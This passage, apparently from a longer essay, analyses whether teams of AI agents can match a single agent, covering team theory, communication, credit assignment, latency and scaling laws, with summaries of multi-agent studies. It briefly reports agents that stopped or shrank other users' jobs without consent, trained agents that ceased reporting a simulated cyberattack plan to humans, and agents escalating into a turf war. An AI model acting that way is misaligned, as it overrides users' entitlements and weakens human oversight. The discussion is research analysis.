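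With full reporting, every member has the same history of observations. We can then replace the team with a single agent that observes the whole list $(o_1, \dots, o_m)$ and chooses the whole list of actions $(a_1, \dots, a_m)$. This agent does what the team does and earns the same reward, so the team's problem becomes PSPACE-complete, like the one-agent problem. If sending messages reduces the reward, the problem is in general NEXP-complete again.

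The benefit of sending messages depends on what the agents can see. The table shows how hard it is to find the best policies. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time.

| What the agents see | No messages | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the whole state | P | P |
| The agents see the whole state only between them | NEXP (three or more agents) | P |
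| The agents see only part of the state between them | NEXP | PSPACE |
| No agent sees anything | NP | NP |

Messages make no difference when every agent sees everything or no agent sees anything, because the agents have nothing to tell each other. Messages matter most when the agents together have all the facts but no single agent does, as with the three systems that designed the plant.

### Two agents and two bits

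A small problem shows how much communication a team can need to be equivalent to a single agent. Two agents each see one fair random bit. They succeed only if both name the exclusive-or of the two bits, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

Without messages, neither agent's bit gives it any information about the answer, so each is right half the time whatever it does. The pair can't succeed more often than either agent does, and it succeeds half the time if both always name 0. If the first agent sends its bit to the second, the second knows the answer but the first still has to guess, so the pair still succeeds half the time. If each sends its bit to the other, both know the answer and the pair always succeeds.

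Either bit alone therefore has no effect on the success rate, but together they raise it from one half to one. A designer who tried only the one-way link might conclude that communication doesn't help with this task. The one-way link would be enough if only one agent had to answer, which is one advantage of an orchestrator that collects reports and acts on them itself.

### What the equivalence assumes

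Pynadath and Tambe's result depends on several assumptions. All members want the same reward. Sending messages carries no penalty, so an agent can report everything it has seen, and messages arrive instantly and without errors. The members interpret messages the same way because they all have the same model of the world and know that the others do. Each member also remembers everything and has enough computing power to act on it as well as possible.

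The assumption about computing power is the hardest for a collection of narrow systems to meet. To act as a single agent would, the chemistry system must respond correctly to the bank's letters as well as to its own test results. A narrow system can't work out the right responses itself. It could follow a table of instructions covering every combination of letters and results, but something more general would have had to write the table.

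Full reporting also defeats one purpose of dividing the work, which was to spare each agent from reading everything.

### Separating the cost of information from the cost of conflict

Pynadath and Tambe took their idea of a team from the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, whose team theory deals with people who share one payoff but have different information. Since the members have no reason to mislead each other, an analyst can calculate what a given arrangement of information is worth to them and subtract its cost. If success in the two-bit problem is worth 1 and each message costs $c$, silence is worth $1/2$, a single message $1/2 - c$ and a full exchange $1 - 2c$. A full exchange is therefore better than silence if $c$ is below $1/4$, while a single message is never worthwhile.

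The same approach can separate two reasons why several agents might do worse than one. Let $V_{\text{one}}$ be the result when one agent has all the information, $V_{\text{team}}$ the result when separate agents share a goal but not their information, and $V_{\text{sep}}$ the result when they share neither. Then

$$V_{\text{one}} - V_{\text{sep}} = \underbrace{(V_{\text{one}} - V_{\text{team}})}_{\text{divided information}} + \underbrace{(V_{\text{team}} - V_{\text{sep}})}_{\text{divided goals}}$$

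Better links can eliminate the loss from divided information, but they may not reduce the loss from divided goals. Suppose the second agent in the two-bit problem earns a reward whenever the first gives a wrong answer. The second agent then has a reason to lie about its bit, and the first has a reason to ignore what it receives. The first agent is right half the time, as it would be with no link.

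In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that a system of agents is not structurally equivalent to a single agent, even if every member is rational. There is no standard way to combine several agents' goals into one, and rational agents can reach an outcome that they all like less than another available outcome. This is compatible with the theorem, which assumes a common goal that Drexler thought a system of agents might lack.

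### One agent for everyone or one agent each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured what happens when each agent works for a different person. In 77 scenarios where several users need the same limited resource, it compared a single agent that serves everyone (the coordinator) with a team that has one agent per user. The agents in a team could message each other, except in a "silent" version. All the agents were general language models that could handle each request in isolation.

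The scenarios take place in four environments:

- Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
- Four programmers each want a fix merged before a software release, but the machines that test the fixes can't get through all of them in time.
- Urgent patients call a fully booked clinic, which has to move a routine appointment for each of them and then rebook the patient it moved.
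- A group orders food or books a trip together, and one member has a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish.

The coordinator did better in all four. The table shows the results for two Anthropic models. Scores for the budget and the release are percentages of the best possible value, and scores for the clinic are the percentage of bookings that succeeded.

| Environment | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
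|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the group orders, the coordinator honoured the specific request about twice as often as the team did. Silent teams rarely honoured it. With the computing budget, silent teams reached 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

With the computing budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. Agents that did act often used tokens on jobs that never finished. The OpenAI models and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between four and seven times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than other runs of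 the same scenario, so open conflict doesn't seem to explain the low totals.

A different remedy worked in each environment. With the computing budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a leader with no jobs of its own, which improved the Claude teams at every size. When they also told the leader to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. For the software release, the team reached 97% of the best possible value when its agents received the release manager's order of priority and a leader immediately dropped the last fix on the list. The coordinator never received that order of priority, so this result doesn't show that a team is better than one agent with the same instructions.

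In the clinic, the best remedy was a set of instructions to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call. With it, the success rate rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5.

### Divided goals or divided information

A coordinator has all the requests in one context and serves everyone, so it differs from the team in both information and goals. The comparison measures only the total loss, $V_{\text{one}} - V_{\text{sep}}$, but some of the study's other conditions help to separate the part due to information from the part due to goals.

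The clinic is the clearest test. In half of its scenarios, each patient's facts arrived in a single call. In the other half, they arrived over two to five calls, sometimes from a relative, so different agents might hold different facts. The table shows the coordinator's lead over the team in percentage points.

| Model | All facts in one call | Facts spread over several calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 | 14 |
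| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 4 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 0 | 25 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 10 | 8 |

Each agent served its own caller in both halves, so a difference in goals can't explain why the average lead grew from 6 points to 20. For three of the five models, divided information caused most of the loss. Opus 5 had a different problem. For 80% of the patients it failed to book when the facts were spread out, some agent had all the facts by the end, but its agents tended to offer these patients a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

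Opus 5 also did better in the clinic when its agents couldn't message each other, with a success rate of 81%, compared with 70% when they could. According to the theorem, free messages can never lower the best result a team could achieve, so the agents must have used them badly. Without messages, the agents could still read shared patient notes and the calendar, which may have contained most of the information they needed.

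In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but the message had entered its context before it ordered in only about half to two thirds of runs. When it had, the agent honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 19% to 36% when it had not. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. This fixed 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for a plain rerun. Late information clearly accounts for part of the loss, but better delivery can't prevent all of it, because even agents with the request in context ignored it about a third of the time or more.

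The software release comes closest to testing $V_{\text{team}}$, the case of separate agents with a shared goal. In one condition, the agents received a charter with instructions to treat the four fixes as one release, agree on an order early and rank the fixes by value. In the hardest scenario, the charter raised the Opus 5 team from 65% to 81% of the best possible value, slightly above the coordinator's 79%. It raised the Sonnet 5 team only from 55% to 58%. The Opus 5 team seems to have lacked mainly a common goal, but the charter also included advice on how to proceed, so it changed more than the goal.

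The losses in this study seem to come more from information that arrived late, or that nobody acted on, than from conflict between users. Opus 5 agents readily gave way once they knew whose fix mattered most. However, Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that compete only mildly and leave room for compromise. They cite separate work at Anthropic in which agents with incompatible goals readily escalated into a turf war. Ranking priorities would not settle a dispute that the agents have reason to continue.

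A common goal doesn't guarantee coordination either. *AgentWorld* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of 3 to 20 agents with different abilities on shared tasks in an online game. The best of four models completed 52% of the tasks. Agents misunderstood each other, confused their roles and lost track of shared plans. All four models were small or older, and a success rate alone doesn't show how well one agent controlling every character would have done.

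### Who earned the reward

Developers could give a team a shared goal by training it on one shared reward, but it is then difficult to work out which member's actions earned that reward. This is called the credit assignment problem. If the finished plant plan is good, the reward is the same whether the chemistry agent deserves most of the credit or wasted a week that the finance agent then made up for.

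One common method estimates what would have happened without a given action. In the two-bit problem, removing either agent's message lowers the success rate from 1 to one half, so each message gets a credit of one half. The credits add up to 1, although the two messages together raised the success rate by only one half. When contributions depend on each other, there may be no correct way to divide the credit.

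Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, tested whether a team can learn without any such estimate. They trained a 120-billion-parameter language model to work as an organisation in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists. All the agents ran on the same model and communicated through a message board, direct messages and shared files.

The organisation's reward was the sum of everything its members earned:

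$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \sum_{t=1}^{T_k} r_{k,t}$$

Here $N$ is the number of agents, $T_k$ is the number of tokens in the record of agent $k$, and $r_{k,t}$ is the reward at token $t$ of that record. The training method compared this total with the totals from other attempts at the same task, in groups of 16. If an organisation earned 14 and its group averaged 10, training made every token its members had written more likely, including the tokens of a specialist that contributed nothing. Over many attempts, unhelpful behaviour should appear about as often in bad organisations as in good ones, so its undeserved credit should cancel out, but this takes a lot of data. Zarov and colleagues used large batches and doubt that the method alone would work for hundreds of agents. The developers of another model, Kimi K2.5, had avoided the problem by training only the orchestrator.

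### What the trained organisation gained

After training, the organisation with eight specialists beat a single agent running on the same model on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Its average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, the score rose from 24% to 39%, and on a test of professional work from 21% to 37%. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it fell from 48% to 42%. Two other models did worse as organisations than alone, which suggests that training on a shared reward helped. However, Zarov and colleagues note that those models may just have been unfamiliar with the software.

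Most of the gain came from extra computation. When a single agent had to write as many tokens as the whole organisation, it recovered about four fifths of the organisation's advantage on the benchmarks where it had trailed. Eight agents that never communicated, with a selector to choose the best answer, came within a point of the organisation on average. The organisation's main remaining advantage was speed, because its members worked at the same time. Zarov and colleagues did not train a single agent with the same amount of computation, so the experiment can't show whether training with the shared reward improved the agents more than ordinary training would have.

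Coordination took up 12% of working time with one specialist and 30% with eight. Zarov and colleagues compared these figures with two simple models for an organisation of $n$ agents in which each link takes a fraction $c$ of an agent's time:

$$u_{\text{all}} = c(n-1) \qquad\qquad u_{\text{tree}} = \frac{2c(n-1)}{n}$$

In the first case, everyone talks to everyone, and in the second, messages follow a reporting hierarchy. If $c$ is set to 12% to match the smallest organisation, nine agents would spend 96% of their time on coordination in the first case and 21% in the second. The measured 30% is much closer to the hierarchy figure. Organisations that coordinated very little or a great deal scored below average. Large teams did best with a coordination share of 15% to 20%, so the largest ones may have been talking more than was useful.

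The shared reward made the agents more helpful to each other. A specialist planned or offered to help a colleague in 10% of runs early in training and in almost 60% near the end. But this didn't carry over to games with individual rewards. In one game, eight agents each chose between a hunt that paid off only if at least six joined and a smaller guaranteed reward. The share that joined the hunt fell from 98% to 56% during training. The agents did not become more selfish in their reasoning, but they focused more on the risk that others would stay away. All of them would have gained from a successful hunt, so the obstacle was uncertainty about what the others would do.

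The shared goal also did not extend to people outside the organisation. In a simulated cyberattack, the agents still refused to take part, but the share of runs in which any of them reported the plan to humans fell from 77% to zero.

Trained with one reward and a deadline, the organisations also learned to keep closely connected work inside a single agent. In software projects, the share of opening plans that gave each specialist a separate component fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent wrote the core of the program and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%. The lead engineers in teams of the second kind made twice as many production steps as their colleagues and devoted 6.5% of their actions to coordination, compared with 31% for the rest.

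Zarov and colleagues fined organisations that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, to force the model to learn to work in a group. Without the fines, the organisations might have hired even fewer. On some tasks, agents lose little by working apart. When Anthropic compared a coordinating swarm of agents with independent agents in a search for security flaws, the two used a similar number of tokens per flaw in the core parts of the code, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. No agent in the swarm relied directly on another's work, so one agent's mistake didn't undermine the rest.

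## Latency and work that must be done in order

Delay matters only where one step needs the result of another. The agents in Anthropic's search for security flaws lost little by working apart because none of them relied directly on another's results. In the plant, by contrast, the engineering system can't design the walls until it has the pressure, and the chemistry system can't correct the pressure until the finance system reports the bank's limit.

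### Serial depth

The serial depth of a task is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. If each letter counts as a step, translating forty unrelated letters has a serial depth of one, and forty translators can finish in the time it takes to translate one letter. Writing a correspondence of forty letters, each a reply to the previous one, has a serial depth of forty, and the letters must be written one at a time however many writers are available.

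*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) expresses the total delay of an agent that takes $k$ steps in order as a sum:

$$D = (m_1 + r_1) + (m_2 + r_2) + \dots + (m_k + r_k)$$

Here $D$ is the total delay, $m_i$ is the time the model takes at step $i$, and $r_i$ is the time that step's tool call takes to go out and come back. For a collection, we can count only the steps at which one part has to wait for another. If each takes about the same time, the sum becomes a product:

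$$\text{waiting time} = \text{dependent exchanges} \times \text{delay per exchange}$$

If each exchange must wait for the one before it, a thousand exchanges take one second at a millisecond each and 2.8 hours at ten seconds each. Three exchanges at ten seconds each take half a minute, so a slow link matters little for a task that rarely uses it.

A single general system must also do some work in order. A language model writes each token after the one before it, so at 100 tokens a second, a chain of reasoning 1,000 tokens long takes ten seconds. A collection of narrow systems that followed the same reasoning would go through the same chain, and would also have to wait for messages at some steps.

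### How many exchanges a task needs

The number of dependent exchanges depends on how cleanly the task divides. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) called systems nearly decomposable if their parts affect each other weakly but not negligibly. His example is a building with perfect outer insulation, good insulation between rooms and poor insulation between the cubicles in each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, those in the same room even out within hours, while the rooms take days to reach a common temperature. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

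Simon concluded that each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, but over a long period depends on them only through aggregates, such as a room's average temperature. Such parts can exchange short summaries at long intervals and lose little.

Suppose designing the plant takes 10,000 steps that must be done in order. If 1% of them need a message from another system and each message takes ten seconds, waiting adds about 17 minutes. If half of them do, it adds about 14 hours. Each message takes the same time in both cases, so the difference comes only from how the task is divided.

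Simon thought that near-decomposability was rare among conceivable systems but common among real ones, including firms, molecules and economies. He also admitted that we might largely fail to observe or understand complex systems without it, so it may look more common than it is. *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds that the idea fits non-linear systems badly, because a small difference in one part can cause a large difference in the outcome. The bank's limit has this effect on the plant. A price just over the limit forces a new pressure and a new design, although one just under it changes nothing, so the chemistry system needs more than a rough average of the costs.

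Drexler claims that blocks of knowledge depend little on one another, which means that knowledge is nearly decomposable. That could be true even if decisions are not nearly decomposable. A chemist and a banker can study for years without meeting, but they may need to exchange figures dozens of times when they plan a chemical plant together.

### Amdahl's law

Even if messages arrived instantly, work that must be done in order would limit what extra workers could achieve. Suppose one worker finishes a job in one unit of time. A share $p$ of the job splits freely among $n$ workers, and the rest has to be done in order. Together the workers need a time of $(1-p) + p/n$, so

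$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/n}$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $n = 10$, the time is 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 and the speed-up is 5.3. As $n$ grows, the second term approaches zero but the first stays at 0.1, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10, however many workers are added.

The law is named after Gene Amdahl, an IBM engineer who argued in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967) that computer builders should not give up on single fast processors. About 40% of executed instructions managed data, and this work appeared to be sequential. Amdahl thought that designers of special-purpose machines might halve that share but were unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. The remaining 13% to 20% would limit the speed-up to between five and seven times. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) points out that the formula itself came later.

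*AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* (2026) describes software that uses a language model first to interpret a request and write search queries, which takes about 28 seconds, and then to score papers, which takes about 25 seconds each. For five papers, the whole process takes an estimated 155 seconds when scoring them one after another and 53 seconds when five workers score them at once, a speed-up of 2.9. The estimated speed-up rises to 4.3 for long lists of papers, because the first step takes about 28 seconds however long the list is.

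The computer scientist John Gustafson argued in 1988 that people who get more processors tend to take on larger problems. Suppose ten workers spend ten hours on a job, with one hour of sequential work and nine hours in parallel. One worker would need 1 + 90 = 91 hours, so the speed-up is 9.1. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, derives Amdahl's and Gustafson's laws from a single model of a queue, but remarks that speed-ups in proportion to the number of processors have been hard to achieve in practice. Gustafson's argument helps a company that wants plans for a hundred plants, but Amdahl's limit still applies if the company wants one plan sooner.

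### When more workers slow the job down

Under Amdahl's law, an extra worker never does harm. The software engineer Frederick Brooks, who had managed large projects at IBM, disagreed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). Brooks's law holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later, although Brooks himself called this an outrageous oversimplification. New people need training, which takes up the time of those who already know the work. If every part of the work needs separate coordination with every other part, $n$ workers also need

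$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

channels between them. Two workers need one channel, four need six and ten need 45.

In one of Brooks's examples, three people have four months for a job of 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one, leaving nine person-months of work and two months to do it. The manager adds two people, and one of the original three spends the third month training them. After that month, at least seven person-months of work remain, and five people have one month left. The product is as late as it would have been without the new people.

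Copies of one AI model would avoid much of this training because they start with the same general knowledge. A new copy still has to learn what the team has already tried, and it adds as many communication channels as a new person would.

Small teams can take too long to build large systems. IBM's OS/360 operating system took roughly 5,000 person-years, and Brooks calculated that ten excellent programmers would have needed ten years to build it, even on generous assumptions. He favoured Harlan Mills's proposal to organise each team like a surgical team, in which one person designs and writes the program while the others provide support. The organisations that Zarov and colleagues trained moved towards a similar arrangement, with one agent writing the core of the program.

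Gunther combined the limits that Amdahl and Brooks had described in one formula for the speed-up from $N$ workers:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{N}{1 + a(N-1) + bN(N-1)}$$

The coefficient $a$ represents the time that workers spend queueing for something they can't use at once, such as the plant simulator. The coefficient $b$ represents the time they spend keeping their copies of shared information consistent, which grows with the number of pairs. If $b$ is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law with $a = 1 - p$. If $b$ is above zero, the speed-up reaches a peak at

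$$N^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{1-a}{b}}$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.01$, the peak is at about 9.5 workers. The table compares the laws for this case.

| Workers | Channels between pairs | Speed-up, Amdahl | Speed-up, Gunther |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 10 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 45 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 30 | 435 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 9.2 | 0.9 |

The job takes longer with 100 workers than with one. The values of $a$ and $b$ depend on the work. According to *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (2008), both can be zero for a parallel text search, $a$ is positive for jobs that need locks or a fixed sequence, and $b$ is positive when computers hold inconsistent copies of an application's state.

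An orchestrator can reduce $b$, because ten agents that report to an eleventh need only ten channels instead of 55. But their messages may then have to wait for the orchestrator to process them, which raises $a$. Gunther's formula describes a bad case, in which all workers make their requests at the same moment, so workers that spread their requests out can do better.

### Agent teams and the limits on speed-up

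Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law on teams of up to five agents. Each team had to complete 20 programming subtasks, with dependencies arranged so that about 90%, 50% or 20% of the work could run in parallel. For five agents, the law gives maximum speed-ups of 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2. The agents in each team used the same general model, so the experiment tests coordination but provides little evidence about narrow systems.

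Teams gained most on the most parallel tasks and almost nothing on the most sequential ones, as the law predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the limit on the parallel tasks, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell clearly short. Across all tasks, teams with fixed assignments had a median speed-up of 1.36. Teams whose agents chose their own subtasks had a median of 0.88, so they were typically slower than one agent. The agents in these teams edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work, and started subtasks before the parts they depended on existed. These teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for the teams with fixed assignments.

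Fixed assignments had a disadvantage too, since a team had to wait for its slowest member. In each round, the slowest agent finished a median of 2.6 seconds later than average, compared with 1.4 seconds when agents could take over each other's unfinished work. On the most sequential tasks, teams with fixed assignments used almost six times as many tokens as one agent and finished 1.13 times as fast. This fits the finding in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that every kind of team did worse than a single agent at planning steps in strict order.

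### Delays at different scales

An exchange takes far longer over some kinds of link than others. The first three rows of the table count only the time light needs to cover the distance, through glass fibre in the second and third rows, so real chips and networks take longer. The row for agents uses the mean times that *AgentR A Stateful and Recovery-Aware Software Architecture for LLM-based Auditable Workflows* reports for three kinds of call to a language model. The row for people uses one word a second, the average typing speed that *Time to Talk* (2025) adopts to make an agent's messages arrive at a human pace.

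| Link | Delay per exchange | 1,000 dependent exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Across a 2 cm chip | at least 0.07 nanoseconds | at least 0.07 microseconds |
| Between chips 20 m apart in one cluster | at least 0.1 microseconds | at least 0.1 milliseconds |
| Between data centres 1,000 km apart | at least 5 milliseconds | at least 5 seconds |
| Between agents that must finish a message | 9 to 25 seconds | 2.5 to 7 hours |
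| Between people who type 50-word messages | 50 seconds | 14 hours |

Agents wait for each other mainly because messages take so long to write. Moving one of two agents to a data centre 1,000 km away adds at least 5 milliseconds to a delay of 9 seconds or more, which nobody would notice. A single neural network would slow down severely if its layers were separated by the same distance. If a model had 100 layers, each in a data centre 1,000 km from the previous one, every token would need about half a second of travel time, and a 300-token answer would take two and a half minutes. A single system with tight links therefore has to stay physically compact, although a team of agents can be spread over a continent.

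Narrow systems don't have to be as slow as language-model agents. A yield predictor only returns a number, so if its calculation is quick, it could exchange results with a loan calculator in the same building thousands of times a second. Delays in language-model teams are therefore a poor guide to delays in a collection of narrow programs. The speed advantage disappears if a language model has to route each result.

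### Delay between the halves of a brain

Distance causes delay inside a brain too. In 1994, the neuroscientist James Ringo and colleagues conjectured that the time signals take to cross between the hemispheres pushes each hemisphere to specialise. Signals have further to travel in a larger brain. If each crossing took 20 milliseconds, a calculation that needed ten crossings would be delayed by a fifth of a second, so doing it all on one side would be quicker.

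Large brains have few of the fast nerve fibres that could remove the problem. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that most fibres in the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the hemispheres, are about as thin in large species as in small ones, and thin fibres conduct slowly. The few thicker fibres in large brains don't make up for the extra distance, according to *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness*.

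Since 1912, researchers have used reaction times to estimate the delay when a signal crosses between the brain's hemispheres. *The optic chiasm* describes the method, in which a person sees a flash on one side and responds with either the left or the right hand. The signal has to cross for only one of the hands, so the difference in response time gives the delay. The method times a single crossing in a very simple task, so it may mostly capture the fastest fibres and miss the delay that matters for complex work.

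Hänggi, Jäncke and colleagues tested the conjecture on human brains in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* (2014). Larger brains had relatively less connectivity between the hemispheres and more within each, regardless of sex, and a comparison across species gave a similar result. The conjecture predicts this pattern, but delay may not be its cause. *Hemispheric disparity theory*, a 2026 paper, attributes a similar pattern to the biological demands of keeping a growing brain fully connected. The two causes are hard to separate, because thicker fibres would shorten the delay but also take up space and make the brain larger.

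Evidence from other species is incomplete. In 2021, *Imaging evolution of the primate brain* noted that no one had comprehensively compared specialisation across primates. *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals* calls Ringo's hypothesis influential and reviews studies of hand and paw preference. About 90% of humans are right-handed, while rats, mice, cats and dogs show no general preference for one side. However, most individual marmosets have a preferred hand despite having smaller brains than cats, so brain size can't be the whole explanation.

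If delay contributes to specialisation, a single general system can come to resemble a collection as it grows. But its parts, unlike those of most collections, would have developed together and would exchange signals directly.

### Ways to wait less, and stale information

Designers can reduce waiting without a faster link by letting a part carry on before it has the latest information. The part may then act on information that is no longer true.

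With asynchronous messages, agents don't stop work to wait for replies or listen for messages. In the plant team, the engineering agent could keep working on the pipes while it waits for a new pressure. In *AgentRadio*, Ren, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that asynchronous messages raised success on questions about large codebases by 10.5 points with one model and 11.3 with another. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) reports that current models can handle several subtasks at once and react to new input without special training, though they don't always match models trained for a particular setting. But any work the engineering agent does after the pressure changes and before it reads the message may be wasted.

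Speculative work means starting on a guess. Suppose the chemistry system takes 20 seconds to choose a pressure and the engineering system then takes 10 seconds to design the walls, for a total of 30 seconds. The engineering system could instead design walls for the three most likely pressures while it waits. If one of the three is right 80% of the time, the average total falls to 22 seconds, but the engineering system produces an average of 3.2 designs for every one it uses. It also has to discard the wrong designs reliably, or the plant may end up with walls designed for the wrong pressure.

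Caching means keeping a local copy of information that would take time to fetch. If the finance system updates its copy of the steel price every hour, and the price changes about once every ten hours, the copy will be out of date about 5% of the time. More frequent updates reduce the error but bring back some of the waiting. In Gunther's law, $b$ measures the effort of keeping copies consistent when many systems hold them and any of those systems may change them.

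All three methods work best when the work is nearly decomposable and so needs few messages. If the pressure changes every few seconds, guesses go wrong, copies quickly go out of date and unread messages pile up. A general system that does all the work in one process can make similar mistakes, such as relying on a figure from early in its context that it has since revised. But the revised figure is also in its context, so it doesn't have to wait for another system to send it.

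### Limits on parallel research

The need to do some work in order matters most in AI research. Many forecasts assume that once AI systems can do this research, developers will run huge numbers of them, and the better algorithms they find will make it possible to run still more. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) objects that standard growth models put no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, even though two teams that make the same discovery achieve little more than one team would.

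Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. AI experiments also have serial depth. If ten experiments each take three days and each builds on the last, the series takes 30 days. More chips let researchers run more series at once, but only technical advances, such as faster chips, can shorten each one. Researchers also have to avoid duplicate work and learn from each other's results. Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that lets more of them do this productively, such as better software for agent teams.

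Progress after automation then depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth in research effort, the usual forecasts of explosive progress hold. If it improves more slowly than research effort grows but faster than technology in general, progress still becomes explosive, but later. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

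Trammell doesn't conclude that these limits will prevent or even delay an explosion. Copies of an AI can start with identical knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and records, so switching from human to machine researchers could cause a large one-time jump in how many can work together. Each copy could also become more capable, even if the number of copies stayed the same. But copies of one model tend to share biases, which currently limits what a large group of them can discover.

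Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, are more confident that growth could become explosive. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. This answers the concern that people will still have to do some tasks, but it doesn't establish how many automated researchers can work on one problem at once.

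Faster and richer links between AI researchers would help them coordinate, but would not shorten an experiment that has to run for three days. A single general system in charge of the same laboratory would wait just as long. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has measured how far AI research can run in parallel, and suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed period to work on the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The results would show at what group size extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work, and how far better coordination tools can raise that size.

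## Bandwidth: what is lost when work is put into messages

An agent can receive a message instantly and still lack the information it needs. The finance system's rejection didn't include the bank's limit, so sending it sooner would not have made it more useful. Some losses occur because the link can't carry enough, and others because the sender picks the wrong things to send or the receiver uses them poorly.

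### One handoff from start to finish

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) measured handoffs in a bookkeeping task. An agent starts with a balance of 50,000 and updates it after each transaction in a ledger. Some entries refer to earlier ones. A reversal, for example, cancels a deposit or withdrawal from three to twelve entries earlier but gives only that transaction's reference number, so the agent has to look up the amount.

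After twelve transactions, the agent's context holds about 5,000 tokens, including a lot of administrative padding. The agent then writes a note giving its successor the balance, any amounts on hold, and the reference numbers and amounts of the last twelve transactions. In one version of the test, the notes were about 183 tokens, less than 4% of the text they replaced.

The new agent can continue the account from this note. If the next entry reverses transaction 9, the amount is in the list. Losing the padding does no harm, but the note also omits the original entries and the steps that led to the balance, so in a long ledger the new agent can't check whether the balance is right. Agents did pass on wrong balances. Late in the ledgers, they miscalculated 283 of 340 percentage fees when the balance they started from was already wrong, but only 3 of 55 when it was right.

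To measure what is lost in a handoff, Anchan and Sen ran the next five transactions twice, once with the same agent and once with a new agent that had only the note. Leaving fees aside, agents that carried on got 5.2% of the steps wrong, while agents that started from notes of 137, 183 and 255 tokens got 3.2%, 2.0% and 1.8% wrong. The handoff improved the work because the new agents had less text to process. After correcting for this, Anchan and Sen estimated that the shortest notes lowered the chance of success over the five transactions by about 7% and the longest by about 1.5%. These estimates are rough, and the true loss could be zero.

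The notes worked well because the designers knew what later entries could refer to, but nobody designing a chemical plant knows which of thirty rejected pressures will matter later.

If each handoff lowers the chance of success by 1.5%, a hundred handoffs lower it by almost 80%. Anchan and Sen, however, point to a system that solved a million-step version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, without a mistake. Each step passed on the exact position of every disc, so the handoffs lost no information. Many narrow systems could also pass on their complete state, which for a loan calculator may be a few numbers. Lossy summaries are mainly a problem for general agents, whose working state is too large and varied to pass on in full.

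### How much a message can hold

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. A language model computes a vector for every token at each of its layers. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much as the token. A 183-token note therefore has less than a twentieth of the capacity of one such vector.

These figures are upper limits, and tokens and vectors carry much less information in practice. A token that the reader expected with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token the reader thought 50% likely carries one bit. Tokens carry the full 17 bits only if the reader considers all 100,000 equally likely. A vector reaches its limit only if every possible setting of its numbers has a different effect on the network, but in practice many slightly different settings lead to the same output.

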